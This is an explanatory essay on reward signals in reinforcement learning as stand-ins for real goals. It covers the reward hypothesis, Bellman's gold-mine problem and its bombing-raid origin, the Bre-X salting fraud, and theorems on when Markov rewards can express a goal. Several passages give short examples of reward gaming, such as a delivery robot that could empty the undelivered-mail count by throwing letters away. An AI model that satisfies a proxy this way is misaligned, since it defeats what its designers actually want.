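# Reward signals as stand-ins for real quantities: gold, dopamine, ratings and game scores

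## What does it mean for a reward to stand for something?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a single number, called the reward signal, and over many rounds it shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk, to play chess and backgammon, and to fit chatbots to their users' tastes. The number nearly always stands in for something people want, such as distance covered, games won, satisfied customers or gold mined. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and some ask whether the brain also reduces many different wants to one quantity.

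### Agent, reward and return

The usual vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a reward and a new state. The reward function assigns a reward to each state and action, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Sutton and Barto count even a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment. Whatever computes the reward is also part of the environment, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

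Suppose a machine at a gold mine can either sift old waste rock or dig toward a seam each day. Sifting yields 2 grams of gold a day. Digging yields nothing for the first three days and 5 grams a day from the fourth day on. The state is the amount of tunnel already dug, and the reward is the day's gold in grams. We can compare two policies, "always sift" and "always dig".

To compare them the agent needs a total. The return is the sum of the rewards to come, and when a task has no natural end the designer usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

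$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, sifting forever has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, which comes to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Digging forever earns nothing for three steps and then 5 × 0.9³ + 5 × 0.9⁴ + …, which comes to 36.45, so the machine should dig. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 4 for sifting and 1.25 for digging, so the machine should sift. The two policies tie at a γ of about 0.74. The mine holds the same gold in both cases, but the discount factor determines whether the machine ever reaches the seam. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximizes the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

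### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is a general claim about goals that Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, put forward on a web page in 2004. Sutton claims that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as trying to make the total of a "received scalar signal" as large as possible on average. A scalar is a single number. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 conference session with Sutton, gives the same date and wording. Sources differ slightly on whom to credit for the idea. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) names Sutton, but the slides that Bowling and colleagues made for their talk also name Michael Littman, another computer scientist. Abel and Herrmann (2025) also credit both men in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture.

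The phrase "well thought of" leaves open how literally to take the hypothesis, which doesn't require that a person keep a running total in her head. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, read the hypothesis as a device for organizing thought about goals, much as economists once used the hypothesis that people maximize expected utility. Sutton and Barto themselves ask, on their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Skalse and Abate (2022) reject the hypothesis in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, while Bowling and colleagues work out the exact conditions under which it holds, without affirming or rejecting it.

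The reward hypothesis is a claim about goals. It differs from the 2021 "reward is enough" hypothesis that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximization of reward. The reward hypothesis also doesn't specify whose goal is in question. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between an agent that holds the preferences itself and a designer who holds them and wants another agent to pursue them. An engineer who rewards a machine in grams of gold is in the designer's position, and the reward is her only way to convey her goal to the machine.

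### From the thing wanted to the behaviour learned

Learning from reward involves four things, and each can diverge from the one before it. The first is the intended quantity, which is what the designer wants more of, whether or not anyone can measure it. The second is the proxy, which is the quantity that an instrument, program or person measures. The third is the number the agent receives, and the fourth is the behaviour it learns.

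| | Intended quantity | Proxy | Number received | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Wealth from the mine | Weight on the scale | 1 per gram | Sifting or digging |
| Ratings | How well an answer serves the user | Stars or thumbs-up | The star count, or the output of a network trained on people's judgements | Answers that people rate highly |
| Game scores | Good play | The points counter, or the final result | Points, or +1, 0 and −1 | Moves |

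The step from intended quantity to proxy rightly gets most of the attention. *Social Impact*, a section of an online textbook on AI, describes a delivery robot whose goal is to have no undelivered mail. The robot could meet that goal by putting all the mail in the garbage. The count of undelivered letters would indeed fall to zero, but the owner wanted people to get their letters, and the count tracked that only as long as delivery was the one way to lower it. Ratings have the same problem, since a user can give five stars to an answer that is pleasant and wrong. A reading on a gold scale is harder to fake, but a heap of gold doesn't add to wealth if digging it out costs more than it sells for.

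In chess, the rules define winning, so a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw matches the goal almost exactly. The match becomes worse when the designer adds rewards for intermediate steps. Abel and Herrmann's slides show a scheme that adds 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Capturing eight pawns, two bishops and a queen earns 1.7, so an agent that does not discount future rewards would score higher by capturing all of these pieces and then drawing than by giving a quick checkmate worth 1. Sutton and Barto warn against such additions because they think designers should use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it.

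The step from proxy to number gets less attention, and it can fail even when the instrument is perfect. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that receives +1 for escaping and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. After much training, it gets no better at escaping. The detector at the exit works, but an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both have a return of 1, so the reward doesn't reflect the designer's wish for speed. A reward of −1 for every step spent inside would give faster escapes a higher return, and so would discounting. With γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step has a return of about 0.39 and an escape on the hundredth about 0.00003.

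Last, the agent may not learn the behaviour that its reward favours. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, far too many to work through. Sutton and Barto note that TD-Gammon, a program that learned to play with exceptional skill, may well choose badly in a large fraction of positions, since most never occur in games against experts. An agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether its reward is good. It may behave badly because it has not learned enough, or keep delivering letters only because it has not yet found the garbage can.

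Dopamine fits poorly in this chain. No designer chose it, and neuroscientists usually read it as a learning signal that reflects how much better or worse things turned out than the animal expected, not as a measure of some good the animal is collecting. Equating reward with feeling would also be a mistake. In the session that Taha describes, Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas distinguished reward from pleasure and pain, using the example of an athlete who endures pain in training for a later goal. They disagreed, however, about exactly how reward and feeling relate.

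### What a reward of 7 means

We learn almost nothing from hearing that an agent has just received a reward of 7. We do not know whether 7 is good or bad for that agent, or whether the agent could have done anything to get 8. An agent might even receive 7 at every step of an endless task, whatever it does. Every policy is then equally good, as Abel and Herrmann point out for any constant reward, so the 7 has no bearing on behaviour.

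In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) base a general account of what rewards mean on a distinction from linguistics. Syntax concerns the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics concerns what the expressions mean. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but mean the same thing. In their account, rewards belong to syntax. Single rewards are like words, and the return (or its expected value) is like a sentence built from them across time and possible outcomes. The meaning is a preference over policies, which is a ranking of ways of behaving. A reward function expresses a goal when the values it gives to policies rank them in the order the goal requires.

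The meaning of a reward sequence depends as much on the rule for combining the rewards as on the rewards themselves. Abel and Ho ask what the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 means. Its sum is 5, which is worse than the 6 from the sequence 0, 0, 0, 6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the first sequence is worth 2 and the second 0.75, so the order flips. Someone who knows every reward but not the discount factor still does not know what the agent is trying to achieve.

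Within a fixed task, many different sets of reward numbers mean the same thing. If the mining machine gets 20 for sifting and 50 for the seam, instead of 2 and 5, the returns with γ = 0.9 become 200 and 364.5, and digging still has the higher return. If 3 is added to every day's reward in the original scheme, both returns rise by 30, to 50 and 66.45, and the difference between them stays the same. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result, a classic of decision theory. When a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, a utility function (an assignment of numbers to whole outcomes) represents them, and multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them leaves every preference unchanged. Converting temperatures between Celsius and Fahrenheit is the same kind of change.

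The numbers still convey more than a ranking. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 7 and 10, the agent is indifferent between the middle one and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst. Doubling all the utilities and adding 5 turns them into 5, 19 and 25, but the point of indifference stays at 70 percent. So a utility of 7 can have an exact meaning, provided that two other points on the scale are fixed.

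Adding the same constant to the utility of every whole outcome preserves preferences, but adding a constant to the reward at each step may not. If the robot in the maze receives −1 per step with no discounting, an exit after ten steps has a return of −10 and an exit after a hundred has −100. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes these returns to +10 and +100, so the robot now does best by never leaving. This problem did not arise in the mine because both policies ran forever and received the same bonus on the same days. Bowling and colleagues state that in their general setting, which includes tasks that end, the per-step reward can be multiplied by a positive constant but not shifted.

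Abel and Ho's account also covers goals that seem to differ in content. Eating out less and cooking at home more express much the same preference over ways of living, but the second is easier to plan from, because a person can think of one dish to cook more easily than all the restaurants to avoid. They give a more exact example of a runner training for a marathon, who might reward herself for every minute by which she beats the previous day's time. If she loses no reward for slower days, she can alternate slow and fast days and collect the reward repeatedly without ever getting quicker. If she loses as much reward for each minute slower as she gains for each minute faster, the cycle adds up to zero and her original goal is preserved. In Abel and Ho's terms, she has then changed the form and kept the meaning. They add that much of the field's attachment to its usual form of reward has come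 more from how easy that form makes the computation than from what it can express.

But meaning in this sense covers only behaviour. Suppose the scale at the mine cannot distinguish gold from brass. The reward function still ranks every policy, and the policy that moves the most yellow metal across the scale comes first. For the reward to "stand for gold", the top-ranked policies must also be the ones that bring in gold. We can't determine whether they are by studying the reward function alone, because the answer depends on the scale and on how much brass there is.

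### Could any number do it, and does this one?

Arguments about reward often confuse two questions. The first is whether any number could express the goal. Abel and Herrmann split this question into parts, since one has to decide what counts as a task before asking which signal can express it. Once those choices are made, the question can be settled by proof. The second is whether the number the designer chose expresses the goal, and answering it requires knowledge of the instruments, the agent and the world it acts in. The robot with +1 at the exit fails only on the second question, because an adequate reward exists but its designer chose another. A person who believes that happiness and justice have no common measure has a problem with the first question. Abel and colleagues observe that writing down a reward function of the usual kind means accepting a ranking of every pair of experiences,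 and a better sensor would not help her do that.

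## What is kept and what is lost when the reward is gold?

Gold seems like an easy case for a reward because it can be weighed, every gram is worth the same, and the purpose of a gold mine is clear. It was the reward in one of the first problems of dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions. Much of reinforcement learning is based on this method. Richard Bellman, who developed it, was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force.

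### Two mines and one delicate machine

Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, imagine an owner with two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single mining machine. Each operation sends the machine into one of the mines. If it survives, it brings up a fixed fraction of the gold still there and can go on working. If it breaks, it brings up nothing, nobody can repair it, and the mining is over. The owner chooses a mine before every operation. Suppose the figures are these:

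| | Anaconda | Bonanza |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in the mine | 100 kg | 200 kg |
| Fraction raised by one operation | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Chance that the machine survives | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Expected gold from the next operation | 42.5 kg | 36 kg |

An owner who looks only one step ahead picks Anaconda. But Bonanza is less likely to break the machine, and if it breaks, the owner loses all the gold it would have dug later.

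Luck decides how long the machine lasts, so Bellman (1955), in *Some Aspects of the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, has the owner maximize expected gold. Let f(x, y) be the expected total when Anaconda holds x, Bonanza holds y and the owner makes the best choice every time. Write p for a mine's survival probability and r for the fraction raised. Then

$$f(x,y)=\max\begin{cases}p_A\,[\,r_A x+f((1-r_A)x,\;y)\,] & \text{(Anaconda)}\\ p_B\,[\,r_B y+f(x,\;(1-r_B)y)\,] & \text{(Bonanza)}\end{cases}$$

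In the top line, the owner has probability p_A of getting r_A x kilograms now and carrying on with a smaller Anaconda and an untouched Bonanza. Otherwise, the owner gets nothing more. The function f appears on both sides because after a successful operation the owner faces the same problem with less gold.

The best choice turns out to be easy to find without ever computing f. Compare working Anaconda and then Bonanza with working them in the opposite order. Both plans leave the same gold in the ground, and the machine has the same chance of coming through both operations (0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765), so everything after the second operation cancels out. Anaconda first gives 42.5 + 0.85 × 36 = 73.1 kg on average. Bonanza first gives 36 + 0.9 × 42.5 = 74.25 kg. Rearranging the general form of this comparison gives Bellman and Lehman's rule, which is to choose the mine with the larger value of

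$$\frac{p\,r\times\text{gold in the mine}}{1-p}$$

or, in words, the expected yield of the operation divided by the probability that it breaks the machine. Anaconda scores 42.5/0.15, or about 283, and Bonanza scores 36/0.1 = 360. (The version in Bellman's 1954 lecture, *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, divides by the fraction of gold left in the mine instead. That must be a slip, since it would send this machine to Anaconda.)

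Every success lowers the score of the mine just worked, so the owner switches back and forth. Here the best order is Bonanza twice, Anaconda once, Bonanza three times, Anaconda again, and so on until the machine breaks. The expected total is about 163.8 kg. An owner who always chooses the mine with the larger expected yield from the next operation can expect about 161.9 kg. This small loss would disappear if both mines were equally likely to break the machine, because the two denominators would then be equal. The same ratio gives the best order for any number of mines, as long as each operation works only one. It fails in some more complicated problems, and Bellman credits the mathematicians Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro with a counterexample.

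### An owner with a debt

So far the reward has been one point per kilogram. Suppose instead that the owner owes 50 kg, will lose the mines if she can't pay, and cares little about any gold beyond that. One successful operation in Anaconda brings up exactly 50 kg, so she can pay with probability 0.85. Bonanza yields only 40 kg the first time, so she would need a second success. Her best second move is Bonanza again, which gives her a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of paying. She should start with Anaconda, even though that lowers her expected total by about 1.2 kg.

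Her choice depends on the exact size of the debt, and not in any steady way:

| Gold needed | Where to start | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 kg | Bonanza | 0.90 |
| Over 40 and up to 50 kg | Anaconda | 0.85 |
| Over 50 and up to 72 kg | Bonanza | 0.81 |
| Over 72 and up to 90 kg | Either | 0.765 |

These owners all have the same mines and machine, and they all want gold. But expected kilograms is the right reward only for an owner who values each additional kilogram as much as the last.

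Bellman and Lehman deal with the others by maximizing the expected value of some function u of the total gold. For the debtor, u is 0 for any total below 50 kg and 1 for any total from 50 kg up. The owner collects u once, when the machine breaks and the total is final. The equation now needs a third quantity, the amount a already mined:

$$f(x,y,a)=\max\begin{cases}p_A\,f((1-r_A)x,\;y,\;a+r_A x)+(1-p_A)\,u(a)\\ p_B\,f(x,\;(1-r_B)y,\;a+r_B y)+(1-p_B)\,u(a)\end{cases}$$

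The state has to include the running total, a. Suppose two owners each owe 50 kg and each have two mines, holding 100 and 160 kg. The first owner already has 40 kg in the vault and needs only 10 more. Either mine would supply that, so she should pick Bonanza, the safer one. The second has nothing in the vault, so she should pick Anaconda, which can clear the debt in one operation, while Bonanza would take two. The gold in the ground is the same for both owners, so no rule based on x and y alone can serve both. With the running total in the state, an agent can pursue, step by step, a goal that depends on the past.

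Bellman and Lehman call the new equation more difficult, and they can solve it only for certain functions u. The debtor's abrupt step isn't one of them in this version of the problem, but there are so few operations to consider that we can list the possibilities. They also ask which owners can ignore what is already in the vault, whatever the survival probabilities are. If u is continuous, there are only two kinds. One values every kilogram equally. The other has an exponential utility, for instance one that grows by a factor of about 2.7 with every 20 kg. An owner with that utility is a keen gambler, and the corresponding ratios are about 63 for Anaconda and 57.5 for Bonanza, so she starts with Anaconda, but she never has to check the vault. Every other owner needs the running total for at least some mines.

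The debtor and the ordinary owner agree when each operation is very short, so that the machine gains a little gold and runs a little risk at a time. Bellman and Lehman found, to their own surprise, that the policy that maximizes expected gold is then best for every owner who prefers more gold to less, including one who only wants to reach a fixed target. I think the easiest way to see this is to compare policies at the same level of risk survived. Always working the mine that currently yields the most gold per unit of risk gives the owner the largest possible pile at every level, so it doesn't matter what she wants the gold for. The two owners disagree in the original problem because gold comes in lumps, and one lump from Anaconda happens to be exactly the size of the debt.

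### What kilograms leave out

In Bellman and Lehman's problem, the owner never chooses to stop the machine, because another operation always adds to the expected total of gold, however little remains, and expenses are not subtracted. After ten successful operations in the best order, Anaconda holds 25 kg and Bonanza about 34 kg. The better of the two next operations has an expected yield of 10.6 kg. If fuel, wages and ore processing cost the equivalent of 12 kg of gold per operation, the owner should stop there, since later operations would yield even less.

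If the price of gold is steady, measuring the rewards in dollars instead of kilograms only rescales them. If the owner expects the price to fall between one operation and the next, early gold is worth more than late gold, and she should start with Anaconda once the expected fall exceeds about 15 percent. A count of kilograms can't reflect this, because each kilogram counts the same whenever it reaches the surface.

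The reward doesn't account for waste or water. At a grade of 1 gram per tonne, which is low but workable for an open pit, producing 100 kg of gold requires digging up and crushing 100,000 tonnes of ore, plus removing any barren rock above it. Many mines then extract the gold with cyanide and have to store the leftover waste behind a dam. Two mines that produce equal weights of gold earn equal rewards, even if one of them poisons a river. Weighing the gold more accurately doesn't help determine how much gold a clean river is worth.

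The ratio rule treats a breakdown only as a loss of future gold. If the machine has a crew, a cave-in that kills them counts the same as a snapped axle that ends the mining.

This omission was more than hypothetical, because the gold in Bellman's problem was itself a stand-in. In memoirs excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman mentions that the gold-mining equation came out of "multi-strike analysis". *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (Klein, 2007) explains that this was RAND's comparison of plans for bombing raids in a nuclear war. The machine represented a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, the mines represented targets, and the gold represented the damage done to them. A machine damaged beyond repair represented a bomber shot down by the enemy.

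Damage, in turn, was supposed to bring victory. Klein describes a 1951 RAND report by Jacob Marschak and M. R. Mickey that treats the military usefulness of damage as the probability of victory it brings. Victory plays the same role here as solvency does for the debtor. Marschak and Mickey considered including expected deaths in the calculation but put the idea aside. According to Klein, the Air Force complained both about RAND studies that ignored the lives of servicemen and about studies that put a price on them.

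The damage figure was incomplete too. Edward Quade, who directed the bomber study, later recalled that a plane shot down thirty miles short of its target earned no credit, whatever damage its bomb or the fallout did there. The study also treated atomic bombs as free until the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled the supply, insisted on a limit.

### What working mines reward

Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to real mining problems, especially truck dispatching. In an open-pit mine, trucks carry rock from shovels to crushers or dumps, and a dispatcher gives each truck its next destination. Most mines still assign trucks to particular shovels by rule of thumb, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025), so learned dispatchers are mostly research projects.

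*Integrating Production Planning with Truck-Dispatching Decisions through Reinforcement Learning While Managing Uncertainty* (De Carvalho and Dimitrakopoulos, 2021) describes a truck-dispatching program meant to keep a mining complex closer to its operational plan and make better use of its trucks. The program practises in a simulator of the mine and receives a reward for each dispatching decision. In a test on a copper-gold operation, metal output improved along with the production targets. This is some evidence that a dispatching reward can track metal output, at least in a simulated mine.

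Designers don't use gold itself as the reward for such a program because it can't be measured in time. A truck needs its next destination within moments, but the metal in its load isn't weighed until the ore has gone through the plant. *Dynamic Dispatching for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Fleet via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that mines judge production over a whole shift, while direct measures of it are hard or even impossible to obtain during dispatching. The designer therefore needs a reward based on something a computer can count straight away.

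The 2025 study names two common measures of dispatching, the tonnage moved in a shift and the match factor, which compares how fast trucks arrive with how fast the shovels can load them. Both are reasonable measures of a fleet, but neither measures how much gold it moves. A truck carrying 200 tonnes of ore at 1 gram per tonne holds 200 grams of gold. The same load at a tenth of that grade holds 20 grams but adds just as much to the tonnage. A program rewarded for tonnes alone would score well by favouring the closest shovel, whatever it is digging. The mine's plan normally prevents this by fixing how much material must go to each destination, which is a good reason to reward adherence to the plan. But that reward is only as good as the plan, which depends on an estimate of where the gold is.

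### Gold in the ground and gold on the assay sheet

Bellman and Lehman's owner knows exactly how much gold each mine holds. A real owner has to estimate it by drilling out cores of rock, crushing them and sending samples to a laboratory, which measures their gold content. The owner then extrapolates from these samples to the whole deposit.

In the 1990s Bre-X Minerals, a small company from Calgary, reported one of the largest gold deposits ever found, at Busang in the Indonesian part of Borneo. By early 1997 its estimate stood at about 71 million ounces, or some 2,200 tonnes, and at their peak the company's shares had been worth around 6 billion Canadian dollars. In March 1997 Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company that was about to become a partner in the project, drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found almost no gold. In May an independent consultancy, Strathcona Mineral Services,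 confirmed that there was no deposit worth mining and that someone had added gold to the samples of crushed rock before the laboratory tested them. Bre-X collapsed within the year, and no court ever convicted anyone of the tampering.

The assays correctly measured the gold in the sample bags, but the samples did not represent the rock in the hill. Drillers usually saw a core in half and keep one half so that others can check it. Bre-X had nearly all of its core crushed, which left little to compare with the samples. People outside the company had to drill and sample new holes to expose the difference.

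Suppose someone salts the samples from Anaconda so that the mine appears to hold 200 kg instead of 100. Its ratio rises from 283 to 567, and the owner sends the machine there first. If the machine's reward is the weight of gold it raises, the first successful operation brings up 50 kg instead of the 100 the owner expected, which reveals the error. If the reward is the estimated size of the deposit, the salting has already had its full effect on the reward before the machine moves.

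The two rewards also differ in how much gold it takes to fake them. A cheat can make a 15 kg bag of worthless rock assay at 3 grams per tonne by adding 45 milligrams of gold, and the estimate then applies that result to a large volume of the hill. He would have to bring a kilogram of gold to fake a kilogram on an accurate scale at the end of the process.

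## Can every goal be written as one number per step?

A count of kilograms couldn't express what the mine owner with a debt wanted. A suitable number existed only once the state included the gold already in the vault. Whether a goal has such a number depends on what we take a goal to be. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference about what happens. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat it as a judgement about ways of behaving in one environment. Both groups look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience, and both find goals that no such reward can express.

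### The four classic axioms

Bowling and colleagues describe everything that happens to an agent as a history, a sequence of observations and actions. A goal is a preference between any two histories, or any two gambles among histories. This preference doesn't depend on the environment, just as someone can prefer quiet streets to noisy ones without knowing which flats are for rent. One policy is better than another if, from some step onward, the gamble over histories it produces is always preferred.

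The first four conditions on such a ranking are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. One of them, completeness, means that for any two prospects, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is not the same as being unable to decide. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a biscuit. But someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a cellist may still be undecided after the hospital adds ten euros to the monthly pay, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

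Transitivity means that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. If they preferred juice to tea instead, no numbers could represent their preferences, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself.

Independence concerns gambles that share a possible outcome. Suppose you prefer the train to the bus, and there is a 30 percent chance that a strike will stop both and you will have to cycle. You should still book the train, since the strike would leave you on your bicycle either way. In symbols, for any prospects A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

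$$A \succsim B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad pA+(1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB+(1-p)C$$

where the curved sign means "at least as good as".

Many people have doubted this axiom. In a standard counterexample, a mother has one sweet and two children, Ann and Ben. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Under independence, a toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either outcome. Bowling and colleagues derive a weaker requirement from independence, sequential consistency, which they think is much harder to reject. It means that what is best from now on can't depend on what could have happened but didn't. If tossing really is better than giving Ann the sweet, the mother should toss again whenever the coin picks Ann, and the same goes for Ben, so neither child ever gets it. If she replies that she has already held a fair toss,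 she is treating "Ann gets it after a toss" as a different outcome from "Ann gets it". Her preferences then satisfy independence, but only because the history includes the toss.

Continuity means there is always a break-even point. If a sunny beach is better than a museum and a wet beach is worse, then at some chance of rain you don't mind which one you set off for. The axiom fails for anyone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get cheaper groceries, but most people who drive to a supermarket do accept a small risk.

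### A reward with perfect memory

A ranking that satisfies these four axioms has a utility function u, and that is already enough for a reward at every step, provided that the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Write h for the history up to now, t for the latest transition (one observation and the action that follows it) and h·t for the two together. The reward is the change in utility that the transition brings:

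$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

If the reward at each step is the change in utility, the intermediate utilities cancel when we add the rewards up, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility at the start. Suppose a patient's day has utility 0 with no tablet, 10 with one tablet and −50 with two. The reward is then 10 for the first tablet and −60 for the second. A reward that depended only on the act of swallowing a tablet would be the same for the cure and the overdose.

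With rewards of this kind, the reward hypothesis holds trivially, as Bowling and colleagues note, but someone still has to compute u(h). For the tablets, remembering a count is enough, but in general the utility may differ for every history. With only ten possible transitions there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, as many as there are states in backgammon, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. A fixed memory will run out, whether it is the agent's or that of an observer who hands out the rewards. Learning is hard too, because an agent never encounters the same complete history twice within one lifetime, so it can't try something different in the same situation.

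### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose you may have to queue before an outing, which is either a concert or a museum visit. Queueing first can make the choice between the outings matter less, but only by a factor that depends on the queue and not on the outings. Writing t·A for "t happens first, then A", we have

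$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[\,u(A)-u(B)\,]$$

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

When γ(t) = 1, both gambles are coin tosses between the concert and the museum. In one, you queue if you get the concert and walk straight in if you get the museum. In the other, it is the reverse. Both gambles give you an even chance of each outing and an even chance of queueing, and under the axiom it makes no difference which outing you queue for.

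The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ, each depending on a single transition, give a utility that represents the preference and obeys

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

In the main step of the proof, we give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0 and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. Replacing A with h and B with the empty history in the equation for differences gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the recursion. Conversely, writing the recursion for two histories and subtracting gives the equation for differences.

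Suppose queueing has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9, the concert is worth 10, and the museum is worth 5. Queueing for the concert is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and queueing for the museum is worth 3.5, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 4.5. For a longer history, the recursion gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. This is the usual return, except that each transition has its own discount. A discount of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, and a discount of 0 marks the end of a task, since nothing afterwards counts. The preference already determines the discount, so the designer doesn't choose it separately.

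Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier results. In 2019 Silviu Pitis argued that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference we might call rational, and he gave three axioms for a discount that varies with the state and action. In 2022 Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh derived Markov rewards from preferences over paths through an environment. Their "memoryless" axiom requires that A is at least as good as B exactly when a step t followed by A is at least as good as t followed by B. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four classic axioms, this axiom is equivalent to their own if γ(t) can also exceed 1.

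Goals that depend on the past can violate the memoryless axiom. For example, many people prefer pizza to soup for dinner, but not if they had pizza for lunch. A Markov reward can express this preference only if the agent's observation at dinner includes what it had for lunch.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the classic axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That is a good answer for someone who miscalculates the odds, but it does not help the woman choosing between nursing and the cello, because her goal itself is incomplete.

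### Goals as ways of behaving

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and Alice knows it completely. They consider three kinds of task:

| What Alice specifies | Example | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Either of two cautious routes | Give every acceptable policy a higher expected return than every other policy |
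| An ordering of policies | The short route, then the long one, then standing still | Put the expected returns in the same order |
| An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length | Reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a halfway point in under twenty | Put the returns of the sequences in the same order |

The orderings can be partial, so Alice may leave some pairs unranked. In the stricter version of the first kind of task, the acceptable policies must also tie for the highest return. Abel and colleagues want these richer descriptions because naming only the best policy leaves out too much. For example, on a grid with a goal and a fire, walking into the fire and never leaving the start are both failures, but Alice may well think one is much worse.

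Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. A version of their proof uses a robot and two lamps. Every evening the robot passes through the kitchen and then the hall, and in each room it leaves the lamp on or off. Its actions don't affect its route, and the state is the room it is in. The owner wants the robot to do the same thing in both rooms, so two policies are acceptable (on–on and off–off) and the other two are not.

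Let K(on) and K(off) be the rewards in the kitchen and H(on) and H(off) the rewards in the hall, after any discounting. The robot visits both rooms in any case, so the return V of a policy is one kitchen reward plus one hall reward. Therefore

$$V(\text{on, on})+V(\text{off, off})=K(\text{on})+H(\text{on})+K(\text{off})+H(\text{off})=V(\text{on, off})+V(\text{off, on})$$

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no such reward exists. For example, a reward of 1 for every lit lamp gives returns of 2 for on–on, 0 for off–off and 1 for each mixed policy. The owner can raise the return of off–off by rewarding dark rooms, but each of those rewards also raises the return of one of the mixed policies.

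Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite goal, in which the agent must do different things in the two states. They add that changing the discount factor or where the actions lead wouldn't help. "Always move in the same direction" fails in the same way on a grid when the state is only the agent's position. These goals violate Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom. The owner prefers the hall lamp on when the kitchen lamp is on, and off when it's off. The kitchen step would therefore have to reverse her preference about the hall, which would require a negative γ(t), and γ(t) can't be negative.

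Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is less worrying. Alice insists that Bob take a particular action in a state he never reaches, and no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. Both policies lead to the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues don't count this demand as a goal, and Alice loses nothing by giving it up.

### Deciding whether a reward exists

A computer can determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given environment and task. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by the expected number of discounted visits. The computer can calculate the visits from the environment, so only the rewards are unknown, and each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities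 with a positive margin or shows that none exist.

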